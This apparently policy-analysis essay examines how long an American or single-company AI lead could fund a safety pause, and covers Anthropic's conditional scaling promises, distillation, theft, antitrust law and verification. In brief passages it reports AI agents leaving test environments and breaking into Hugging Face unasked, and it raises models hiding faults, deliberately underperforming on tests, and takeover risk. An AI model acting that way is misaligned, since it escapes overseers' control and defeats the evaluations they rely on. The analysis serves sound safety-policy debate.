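Governments can gain from claiming a lead and from warning that they might lose it. Rendall and colleagues quote President Donald Trump saying in September 2026 that "we are leading China, and all others". A president gets credit for a lead, and Trump's government also uses the race as a reason to remove regulations. Trump was right that the US was ahead of China, since the best American models scored higher than the best Chinese ones on most general measures. But he didn't say how large the lead was, and a large lead would weaken the case for hurrying.

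The Chinese government has reasons to want the gap to look small. If Chinese models have nearly caught up, China's companies look like good suppliers and American export controls look useless. China Daily's report of a record-low gap in October fits that interest, but the figure came from an American source, Bloomberg Intelligence. Its real weakness is that it compares just two models, which readers would have missed if they judged it only by where it came from.

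## How long a pause could a lead pay for?

A leader can pause without falling behind only until its nearest rival reaches the level at which the leader stopped. In July 2026, the United States could have paused for about five to eight months if Chinese companies had kept up their pace, and perhaps a year if they had slowed down without new American models to learn from. A single American company could have paused for only weeks. The main proposals aim to gain a year or two, or much longer, so these leads aren't long enough by themselves.

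### The argument for spending a lead

The argument has four steps:

1. The leader is *M* months ahead of its nearest rival.
2. It can therefore stop improving its models for up to *M* months without falling behind.
3. Safety researchers can use that time to make the next models less dangerous.
4. The leader resumes while it is still ahead, so it hasn't lost anything it needed to keep.

In an interview with Schneider (2025) for ChinaTalk, Amodei agreed that China would jump ahead if the United States simply slowed down, and he wanted export controls to create a margin first. He suggested that with a two-year lead, the United States could perhaps spend six months of it on safety. That is a quarter of the lead, and the same share of an eight-month lead would be two months.

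Step 2 holds only if *M* is the catch-up time, counted from today. In July 2026, scaling01's forward-looking gap between Claude Mythos Preview and Moonshot was 8.6 months, but more than three of those months had already passed, leaving a catch-up time of 5.3 months. If American companies had paused in July for the full 8.6 months, Moonshot would have been ahead for the last three.

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, an August 2026 report by Fist, Khan and colleagues for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, contains a similar pair of figures. It put the Chinese lag at about eight months, but estimated that the United States had only about four more months before Chinese organisations could widely use a model as capable as Mythos.

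Step 4 shortens the pause further. A leader that pauses for the whole catch-up time resumes level with its rival. It still needs time to train and test a better model, while the follower keeps improving. If training and testing take two months, a catch-up time of 5.3 months allows a pause of at most 3.3 months.

The forecast can also be wrong. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have matched Mythos Preview by 4 November, about seven weeks earlier than scaling01 had projected. American companies released better models in the meantime, so Moonshot may have had more to learn from than it would have during a pause. Still, a government that had counted on five months might have had less than four months.

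### What changes the catch-up time?

The table starts from the simple estimate of 4.8 months, which is Mythos Preview's lead of 5.5 ECI points divided by Moonshot's pace of 1.15 points a month. The other rows show the results of hypothetical changes.

| During the pause | How long the lead lasts |
|---|---|
| Moonshot keeps its pace | 4.8 months |
| Moonshot slows to half its pace | 9.6 months |
| New chips make Moonshot a quarter faster | 3.8 months |
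| The leader has an unreleased model 3 points above Mythos | 7.4 months |
| A rival steals the best model after two months | 2 months |

A leader may have more time than outsiders think, because it has unreleased models they don't know about. But it could also have less time, because the follower may have unreleased models that the leader doesn't know about.

A follower that has been learning from the leader may slow down when the leader pauses. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, puts the American lead at about four to eight months. But it estimates, without showing a calculation, that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. If China would need four to eight months at its present pace, taking a year would mean progressing at one third to two thirds of that pace.

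Much of that slowdown could come too late to help. During a pause, followers can keep learning from the models already on sale. They lose the better models that would have come next, which matter most to a company that has already caught up. The leader gains more time if its best model is unreleased, as Mythos Preview was, or if it can stop rivals from copying.

*America First*, a newsletter article, proposes measuring how much of each foreign release depends on the public capabilities of American models. If the share is large, an American slowdown might work nearly as well as a global one and could start much sooner.

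### How many months does copying save?

There is evidence of large-scale copying. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to TokenFeed's *Anthropic warns Washington win the AI race or lose the ending*. The accusation comes from a competitor, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much they improved the Chinese models.

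Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, can save a follower a lot of computing power. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trial and error, which takes a huge number of attempts. The follower can skip many of them because the stronger model's answers already show what a good solution looks like. Anthropic's Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that Chinese laboratories use distillation to stay close behind and make up for their shortage of computing power.

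Fist and colleagues cite an American industry estimate that countering distillation could add about seven months to the lead. Added to their own estimate of eight months, that makes about 15 months, which is the middle of the 12 to 18 months that Chhabra gave in July for a lead without distillation. Both figures come from American industry and may share a source, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

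Chinese companies rely on more than copying. The Institute for Progress report cites a White House assertion that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips through cloud services in Thailand. Copying through distillation also works better with more chips, because a small model learns less from a much larger one than a big model would. Tighter chip controls would therefore make distillation less useful, so the months that each policy is supposed to add to the lead may partly overlap. Fist and colleagues think that, in the best case, American policy could extend the lead to more than two years.

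### What if someone steals the model?

Theft could end a lead overnight, because whoever steals a model's weights has the model itself and not just the imitation that distillation produces. According to the Institute for Progress, well-resourced, state-backed groups can already steal weights, and AI companies can't stop them. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it through theft or distillation.

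If the chance of theft is 5 percent a month, a lead has a 77 percent chance of surviving a five-month pause and a 54 percent chance of surviving a year-long one.

The risk of theft is a reason for better security, but not clearly a reason against pausing. A company that races ahead exposes a more powerful model to the same thieves. The AI Futures Project argues that a country that slows development while rushing to improve security could end up with a larger lead once AI surpasses people. Without better security, China could steal each new American model soon after it is finished.

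### Slowing down instead of stopping

Much of the debate is about "pacing", which usually means slowing development without halting it. A leader can sustain a slowdown for longer than a full pause. The American frontier was rising by about 1.6 ECI points a month and Moonshot's models by 1.15, so American companies could have slowed to 72 percent of their pace without losing any of their lead in points.

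If American developers halved their pace, a lead of 5.5 points would last about 16 months, and the American frontier would end up about eight months behind where it would otherwise have been. If they stopped completely, the lead would last only 4.8 months, and the frontier would be delayed by the same 4.8 months.

Slowing down has an advantage only because the two speeds differ. If Moonshot also gained 1.6 points a month, either method would delay the frontier by about 3.4 months before Moonshot caught up.

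### Pausing alone

Which rival is nearest depends on who pauses. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, sorted plans for avoiding an AI takeover by how much political will they require. In Plan A, countries agree to slow down together. In Plan B, the US government acts without such an agreement. In Plan C, the leading company spends its own lead on safety with little government help. In Plan D, even that company is mostly unwilling to do this, and a few concerned employees do what they can. The AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* uses the same four labels.

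A company that pauses alone has to worry about its competitors at home. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic was never more than seven weeks behind OpenAI on the day of a major release. OpenAI could therefore have lost first place by pausing alone for two months, even with China half a year behind.

Anthropic tried a small version of a pause when it postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the delay.

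Six weeks is about as long as the gaps that had separated Anthropic from OpenAI, so Anthropic could lose its place by delaying. But the delay affects only an unreleased generation of models. Anthropic still sells its current models and can keep improving them, so it may lose less than six weeks of progress. Gangwar (2026) notes in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic wants other AI companies to delay too, which would protect its position as well as slow the industry.

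A company that stopped altogether for much longer would also lose revenue, and with it some of the chips its safety researchers need.

### An American pause

If all American companies stop together, the nearest rival is Chinese, and the pause can last for months instead of weeks. The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing down only in the United States would gain at most about a year, unless China chose to slow down too. It suggests several ways to do it:

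- Companies stop improving their models for a while and use all their computing power to serve outside customers.
- They spend at least 70 percent of their computing power on customers and 25 percent on safety research, and publish that research so that they gain little by disguising other work as safety.
- They use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research.
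- Outside assessors estimate the risk from each company's work, and the government sets a maximum.

The nine-month rule is much stricter than Anthropic's own 14-day wait or the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law. Its wait is also slightly longer than China's eight-month lag, so American companies would be doing their research with models no better than China's best, although their customers could use newer ones.

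Support for slowing down grew quickly in the summer of 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not ask for an immediate pause.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower progress. He proposed that evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably.

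Karpf objects to letting companies decide how fast to go, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what kind of lead Amodei has in mind, on which capabilities, by how much and for how long. This matters for a pause because a lead in hacking could run out while the average on a general index still showed a lead of months.

### A pause that includes China

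If every country stops and can check that the others have stopped, nobody's lead shrinks, so the size of the lead doesn't limit how long the pause can last. It still affects who will agree, because the leader may not want to give up a large advantage and the follower may not want to stay in second place. A lead also gives some protection against cheating because, in Gan's analysis, each side needs time to respond if the other secretly carries on.

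The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* is the most ambitious of these proposals. It would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In an interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the project's Daniel Kokotajlo describes an agreement in which the United States and China slow AI research, publish how they do it and let other companies and countries catch up. The leader would deliberately give up its lead, which could make the agreement more attractive to China and less attractive to Americans who see the lead as their main protection.

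Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) raises the common objection that a moratorium would need every government and computer company to obey it. Kokotajlo's team replies that about 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare and inspect, and that a secret project using smuggled chips would be too slow to keep up. But even the plan's supporters give it, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

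Amodei seemed to change his position on a global pause within a week. On 30 November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". On 6 December, he wrote that Anthropic and the American industry should not pause alone, but should join a verifiable global pause that included China. International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) quotes him as saying the chances were "very low" but "we should try".

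The reasons he gave in November only partly explain the difference. One was that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and a verified global pause would keep them from doing so while it lasted. His other reasons, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely, would also count against a global pause.

Amodei thinks a "global slowdown" is more realistic. Democracies would regulate the pace of their own companies, which would use up some of their lead, while chip controls, action against distillation and better security would extend it by slowing China "enough that we can afford the pacing in democracies". He also expects China to slow down somewhat on its own, because AI threatens the Communist Party's control.

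Amodei hopes to gain at least a year or two for safety work. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that this time would come from a global pause, while 정 (2026), in *美만 AI 개발 멈춰선 안 돼"⋯앤트로픽, 中 포함 국제공조 강조*, reports that it would come from the slowdown measures. Either way, a year or two is longer than the five to eight months that China needed to catch up, based on July's trends. If China won't join a pause, the plan depends on slowing China down.

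### Could a few months buy much safety?

Kokotajlo doubts that a lead would give developers enough time to make superintelligent AI safe. He thinks the work will probably take more than a year, and isn't sure that human researchers could do it in ten. One reason is that a capable model might hide its faults until it no longer has to, so ordinary testing would miss them. Developers may also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and redo some training, and each stop would use up part of the lead.

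Amodei is more hopeful, partly because researchers now have more to study. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models could barely act on their own or deceive anyone. Current models do both, so researchers can examine their faults directly and test fixes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, but considers Anthropic's safety standard badly inadequate.

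The AI Futures Project thinks even a year could reduce the danger substantially. In the example Gan used for the 75 percent risk of a full-speed race, limiting each of three companies to a risk of roughly 1 percent a month cuts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China.

The monthly risk limit has to fall as the pause gets longer. At 1 percent a month each, three companies together reach a 40 percent risk after 17 months, about as long as the full-speed race would last. If slowing down stretched the dangerous period to 30 months, the same monthly risk would bring the total to 60 percent, and each company would have to stay just below 0.6 percent a month to keep it at 40 percent. Extra time reduces the danger only if companies use it to make each month much safer.

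The leader also has to choose when to use its lead. The AI Futures Project thinks time is most valuable late in AI development, when models are more dangerous but can also help with safety research. Slowing down earlier may leave less of a lead for that stage. But a government that waits might change its mind, or not agree that the dangerous stage has begun until it is well under way. The group's members disagree about whether to slow down sharply now, though all favour a moderate trial slowdown.

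### What if the rivals are level when the pause ends?

A pause that lasts until a rival catches up could end in the most dangerous kind of race. In the Armstrong model, two equally capable teams take no precautions. A leader that used its entire lead for safety work might therefore have to abandon the precautions it had just developed, unless using them took little time.

The AI Futures Project argues that the United States could speed up again before China overtook it. That requires the government to notice in time that China was catching up. Released models are a poor warning, because a Chinese company could have a better one it hasn't released.

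Parrack gives a stronger reply, based on computing power. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much as China, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Because extra chips bring diminishing returns, he thinks the American laboratory would do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. After six months at that pace, it would be more than five months ahead again.

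On the same figures, the American laboratory could match its rival's speed with about 29 percent of its own computing power and use the rest for safety, security and customers. The argument fails if the rival can copy each advance as fast as the laboratory makes it, or if export controls stop working. A restarted race between equals would also be dangerous while it lasted, even if the United States were likely to win.

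Another problem with a long pause is that companies may keep buying chips. If the agreement collapses, they could resume with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as they had when they stopped, and AI would then improve much faster than if nobody had paused. Kokotajlo therefore wants the countries to agree to destroy any data centres built during the pause if the agreement breaks down. A pause of a few months would leave much less unused computing power.

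A slower pace may reduce the lead by less than a simple calculation suggests. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. If more careful work prevents such setbacks, the company may lose little time overall.

### Would the lead be better spent on defence?

A leader could keep developing AI and use its advantage to prepare for when rivals have the same abilities. Fist and colleagues note that holding back American models reduces risk only until Chinese or open-weight models catch up. They want the government to pay for AI systems that find and repair flaws in important software, and for better detection of new diseases.

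A pause could weaken these defences. Fist and colleagues estimate that AI's hacking abilities double about every five months. At that rate, defenders with an eight-month lead have models about three times as capable as the attackers'. If the defenders' models stopped improving for five months while the attackers' kept improving, that advantage would fall to about 1.5 times.

But defenders could keep using AI while development is paused. Chips that companies would have used for training could run more copies of existing models to search for flaws. Parrack argues that, even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could deploy about nine times as many AI workers. More copies can't always replace a better model, especially if the existing model can't find the flaw.

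Better defences against foreign hackers also do little to prevent the leader's own models from escaping its control. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents left their test environments and broke into Hugging Face without being asked. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. An American lead over China does not reduce that risk unless somebody uses the time to make the models safer.

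Fist and colleagues would divide the resources between the two dangers. Their Institute for Progress report proposes setting thresholds in advance for which kinds of automated AI research are too risky. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move people and chips into safety research, defence or new uses for existing models. The rest of its AI research could continue, possibly much faster than today.

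## Can a promise to slow down depend on the size of the lead?

Anthropic has promised to delay its most powerful models if it is far enough ahead of its competitors. It hasn't defined how large a lead is enough or how it would measure one, and its rivals in 2026 were probably too close for the promise to apply. A promise that depends on whether rivals also take safety measures can work even in a close race, but only if somebody can check what the rivals are doing.

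### Anthropic's three promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the company's voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. It took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. An appendix contains three promises that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. | It will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release as needed until it has one, or until it no longer believes it has a "significant lead". |
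| Anthropic has strong evidence about every competitor that has a highly capable model or soon will. The evidence shows that all of them can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. | It will at least match those competitors' overall safety, and delay as needed until it does. |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safety measure, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. | It will make a significant effort to match the measure, but won't necessarily delay anything. |

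Only the first promise depends on a lead. The other two depend on what competitors do about safety, however far apart the companies are.

Anthropic does define "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost, within a factor of five. The company also considers the threshold met if AI progress doubles in pace, so that two years' progress happens in one, AI's own research work is a plausible cause, and progress looks likely to speed up further. For example, if better algorithms and more computing power together normally brought a ninefold improvement each year, a doubled pace would mean an 81-fold improvement in a year.

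The policy doesn't define "soon", "clear evidence" or "significant lead", and it gives no test, number of months or list of competitors. Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret it, and a yearly outside review covers only whether the company followed its procedures. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of the three situations applies.

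Outsiders would learn something about the lead if Anthropic decided that the whole industry's risk is high but went ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk. Anthropic would then have to report what it knows about how its models and safety measures compare with its competitors'.

### Does the first promise apply already?

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, but the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic meant or when it expected them, so outsiders can't tell whether a highly capable model is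 "imminent".

Even past progress was hard to judge. In August, Anthropic reported that AI progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, though Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

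Even if a highly capable model is imminent, Anthropic's promise to slow down applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If "soon" means within six months, a competitor a few months behind is enough to release Anthropic from the promise.

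Clear evidence is harder to get when there are several competitors. Suppose Anthropic has five serious rivals, and each has a 10 percent chance of building a highly capable model within six months. If those chances are independent, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one succeeds. To be 95 percent sure that none will, Anthropic would have to put each rival's chance at about 1 percent.

The wording therefore lets Anthropic go ahead when it is unsure, because a company that knows little about its rivals' unreleased models can't have clear evidence that it is alone.

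Anthropic may also pause whenever it thinks fit, even when no commitment requires it, as it clarified in April (Anthropic, 2026). According to Lotz, Amodei said November's delay in pretraining was needed to protect the next model's weights and improve its alignment.

### One leader, four measures

A made-up example shows how much depends on the missing definitions. Company A finishes a highly capable model on 1 January and can't yet show that the risks are contained. Company B is its only competitor. A has made Anthropic's first promise and added its own definitions, taking "soon" to mean within six months and a "significant lead" to mean at least three months. Computing power isn't measured in months, so if A has twice as much as B, it treats that as both a significant lead and clear evidence that B won't catch up soon.

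| Measure | Position on 1 January | Is A bound? | When is A free to resume? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best public model | B's models match A's after six weeks | No | It never has to stop |
| Best internal model | B will match A's new model in eight months | Yes | 1 June |
| Benchmark for automated AI research | B's public model is 30 points behind and B gains 3 points a month | Yes | 1 August |
| Computing power | A has 2.5 times as much as B | Yes | When B has more than half as much as A |

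A can resume earlier on any of these measures if it finds a strong argument that the risks are contained.

Comparing public models gives the wrong answer because A's new model isn't among them. Comparing internal models is right, but A would have to know about B's unreleased work. Based on the benchmark, B appears to need ten months to catch up, but it really needs eight because its unreleased model scores six points higher than its public one.

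Measuring the lead in computing power causes a different problem, because a pause gives B time to catch up on models but doesn't take any chips away from A. If B buys no more chips and A never finds its safety argument, A has to stay paused forever.

The definition of "soon" matters as much as the measure. If "soon" meant within a year, A would be free of its promise on all three measures based on models, because B would catch up in six weeks, eight months or ten months, depending on the measure.

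A also never has to give up its whole lead. The longest delay is the catch-up time minus the lead that A may keep. Measured on internal models, that is eight months minus three, or five months. If "significant" meant three months, a lead of a few weeks, like OpenAI's over Anthropic in early 2026, would require no delay.

### What if a careless rival is close?

None of Anthropic's three promises requires a delay when a competitor with weak safety measures is close behind, even though a close rival that might cut safety is what starts a race to the bottom. The first doesn't apply because the competitor will soon have a highly capable model. The second applies only if every close competitor is careful, so one careless company frees Anthropic from it even if all the others have excellent safeguards. The third never requires a delay.

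Even if every company made the first promise, it could bind only the first company to build a highly capable model, because every later company would have a competitor that already had such a model.

The second could bind several companies at once, since each would have to match the others. But if no company begins with strong safety measures, none of them has to introduce any. The copying strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han analysed had the same weakness.

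The third promise fits what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's good practices. For example, when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few do so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This could quickly spread a safety measure that places little burden on companies, but it is less likely to spread a burdensome one. Anthropic's own promise doesn't cover measures that would burden it more than they would burden its competitor.

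### Why Anthropic gave up its earlier promise

Anthropic's original promise, made in 2023, did not depend on competitors. GovAI's analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic added the promises about competitors in February 2026, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*.

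Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that the danger to society comes from all developers together. If one company paused development to work on safety while the others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates the steps it plans to take whatever others do from stricter ones that it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone.

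Gan's model of three racing labs supports this argument only in part. A lab that slowed down alone reduced the risk of catastrophe, though by far less than a common rule did. A pause by one company would make the world less safe, as Anthropic fears, only if the loss of its safety research or its influence outweighed that reduction.

Under the original policy, a company had to pause if it reached a new level without adequate safeguards. Under version 3.4, Anthropic's plans for the automated AI research threshold are to do ambitious security research, keep records of all critical development work, systematically test its models' alignment, improve how it tests its safeguards, and publish reports with outside review. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt protection strong enough to stop even state-backed thieves and malicious employees, but Anthropic itself has to meet that standard only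 if one of its promises about competitors applies.

Mowshowitz objects to the strategy of staying at the frontier to improve everyone's safety. A company that races for both capability and safety pushes its rivals to do the same, and he doesn't think the gain in safety justifies the added pressure on capability when Anthropic's own safety standard is inadequate. He also points out that Amodei admits a race to the top can work from second place, though less powerfully, which weakens one reason for refusing to fall behind. In October, Mowshowitz took Anthropic's stock-market filing to mean that it would not pace the frontier alone. That reading turned out slightly too pessimistic, because the company delayed its next pretraining run in November without waiting for its rivals.

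The old promise was less firm than it looked, because Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The new version at least states its conditions openly. But an unconditional promise has the advantage that the company has to announce any change to it. Under the new promise, Anthropic can decide privately that its lead isn't significant and carry on, and outsiders may never know that it considered the question.

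### What have OpenAI and Google DeepMind promised?

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies also mention rivals, but mainly as a reason to do less. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. To do so, it would have to conclude that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and remain more protective than the other developer.

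The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are looser. They recommend some safety measures to the whole industry, because these do society little good unless everyone adopts them, and warn that the company's own adoption may depend on whether others adopt them too.

Neither condition depends on a lead. A careless rival a year behind could trigger OpenAI's condition if the rival's system were dangerous enough. OpenAI's condition is the stricter of the two because staying safer than the other developer sets a minimum, though a low one if that developer has almost no safeguards. If two companies each promised to be slightly safer than the other, they couldn't both succeed at once, so at least one would have to keep improving.

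OpenAI's promise in its 2018 charter does depend on position. OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to artificial general intelligence first, and start helping it. Under the charter, a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. But the charter doesn't specify who estimates that chance, and it leaves OpenAI to decide whether the other project shares its values. The promise is also more demanding than Anthropic's first promise, because a follower that starts helping its rival gives up the race, while a leader that delays can keep a significant lead.

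### Who would admit to being ahead?

If only the leader has to slow down, every company has a reason to deny that it leads. It can point to a rival's good score on a public test, keep its own best model secret, or choose the measure on which the gap looks smallest. A follower gains if the leader stops because it believes the follower is far behind, so the follower may also hide its best model.

These incentives conflict with the usual ones. Companies normally want to tell customers and investors that they are ahead, and followers want to appear to have caught up. A company might therefore call itself the leader in an advertisement but only one of several close competitors in a safety report. Both claims could be accurate if the advertisement referred to coding and the report to automated research.

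Honest mistakes can have the same effect as false claims. In March 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could easily have known which of them had the better internal model. If both thought they were level, neither would have had to slow down, even if one was ahead. If each thought it had a large lead, both would have slowed down.

When leads are small, a promise to slow down may bind nobody, even if every company is honest and well informed. Suppose three companies are spaced two months apart, and each has promised to slow down if it has a "significant lead" of three months. The first company is only two months ahead of its nearest competitor, so none of them has to slow down, even if all three are developing models they consider dangerous. Lowering the threshold to one month would bind the first company, but only for a month.

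### Would a different trigger work better?

A promise to slow down can be triggered by a company's lead, by what its own models can do, or by what its rivals do. Each requires different information:

| Trigger | What somebody has to know | When it fails to slow anyone down |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the lead | The leader's and every rival's best models, including unreleased ones | All the leads are small |
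| The company's own capability | What its own models can do | The company abandons the promise because rivals continue |
| Rivals' verified conduct | Whether each rival is keeping to the agreed measures | One important rival refuses to take part or let anyone check |

A capability trigger, like the one in Anthropic's original policy, is the easiest to apply because a company can test its own models, but even this isn't easy. Anthropic clarified its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and changed it again in July. Under the July definition, steady or slowing progress doesn't count as a dramatic acceleration, even if it would have been far slower without AI. Because benchmark scores reflect only earlier research, a company that waits for them to rise faster may act too late.

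A trigger based on rivals' conduct suits a close race better than one based on the size of the lead. Two level companies can each promise to keep to a limit as long as the other does, and neither has to admit to leading. But compliance is difficult to verify, and one company's refusal can undo the arrangement for everyone.

The two can be combined, so that a limit begins when AI reaches a dangerous capability and whether it continues depends on what rivals do. Someone would still have to define which capabilities are dangerous, but wouldn't need to convert a gap in scores into months.

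The limit should also be easy to check. A waiting period before a company uses a new model for AI research has a start date and an end date, so an evaluator inside the company could confirm it from internal records. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a model by the AI Futures Project to estimate how much delay different limits would produce, and stresses that the estimates for the longer wait are very uncertain.

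| Limit | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait from January 2027, for every improvement to a model | 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Pretraining is only part of the work, and the company's other research continued. A promise to delay for six weeks therefore means little unless it specifies which work has to stop.

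### The White House Accord and antitrust law

The White House Accord of September 2026 provides for audits and safety controls, and Amodei notes that it encourages the use of evaluators with deep access inside companies. It sets no penalties for violations and no limit on speed, so Gan expects that it won't slow the race.

The accord could still make Anthropic's second promise more useful. That promise depends on strong evidence about competitors' safety measures, which audits could provide. Audits would help less with the first promise, unless auditors also compared the companies' unreleased models and were allowed to report which company was ahead and by how much.

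American antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree among themselves on a pace. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between competitors to limit what they produce is one of the clearest examples. An agreement to hold back new models could look very similar.

An agreement between competitors can break US antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that a defence under the Sherman Act can't rest on the idea that competition itself is unreasonable. AI companies would be making much the same argument if they defended an agreement to slow down by saying that competition made them careless.

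Agreements on how to test a model are probably easier to defend than agreements on when to release it, since competitors in many industries set common safety standards. The government could also set the pace by law, and companies are generally free to lobby together for such a law. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that Anthropic planned to bring governments, researchers and rival companies together to work out whether a coordinated slowdown was practical.

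Conditional promises are one way for companies to avoid an agreement with each other, because each company can decide on and announce its own. But the more closely their promises match, especially after private meetings, the more easily a court could infer that they had agreed. If evaluators checked each company separately and published only whether it kept its promise, competitors would have less need to exchange plans.

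### What would an American promise to China require?

Suppose the United States promised to slow down as long as it was at least six months ahead of China. To apply that promise, both governments would have to agree on which models to compare, including unreleased ones, and on a test that neither side could train for.

Even a perfect test could prove only that a model has an ability, not that it lacks one, because someone could make the model do badly on purpose. China would gain by looking further behind than it was, because the United States would then have to keep waiting. The United States would gain by showing only its weaker models, which would make its lead look smaller. Inspectors would therefore have to search both countries for stronger, undeclared models, which is much harder than testing the declared ones.

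Inspections would also have to be frequent. If inspectors came every three months, a country that secretly kept advancing at the American frontier's recent pace could gain nearly five ECI points between visits. That is almost as much as Claude Mythos Preview's estimated lead over the best Chinese model in July.

A promise about conduct would be easier to verify than one that depends on the size of the lead. Each country could limit the computing power it uses for AI research and let inspectors check its data centres. Inspectors would have to know how many chips each country has, where they are, and what they are doing. What the chips are doing is the hardest to check, because the same chips can run existing models for customers or train a new one.

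Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking three things inside companies: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Anthropic has published its own figures and plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. The first and third measurements would help verify a limit on research. Neither would show which country was ahead, but a limit that applied equally to both wouldn't require knowing that.

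The existing arrangements between the two governments are far more modest. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Either country could use a hotline to report that it had lost control of a system, but not to verify that the other had slowed down.

The order of the promises matters too. Amodei wants American companies to join a full pause only if China does. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research first, partly to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to build superintelligence anyway, the United States would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. At that point Lifland's plan would need a good estimate of the lead, because the United States would go faster than necessary if it underestimated the lead and could fall behind if it overestimated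 it.
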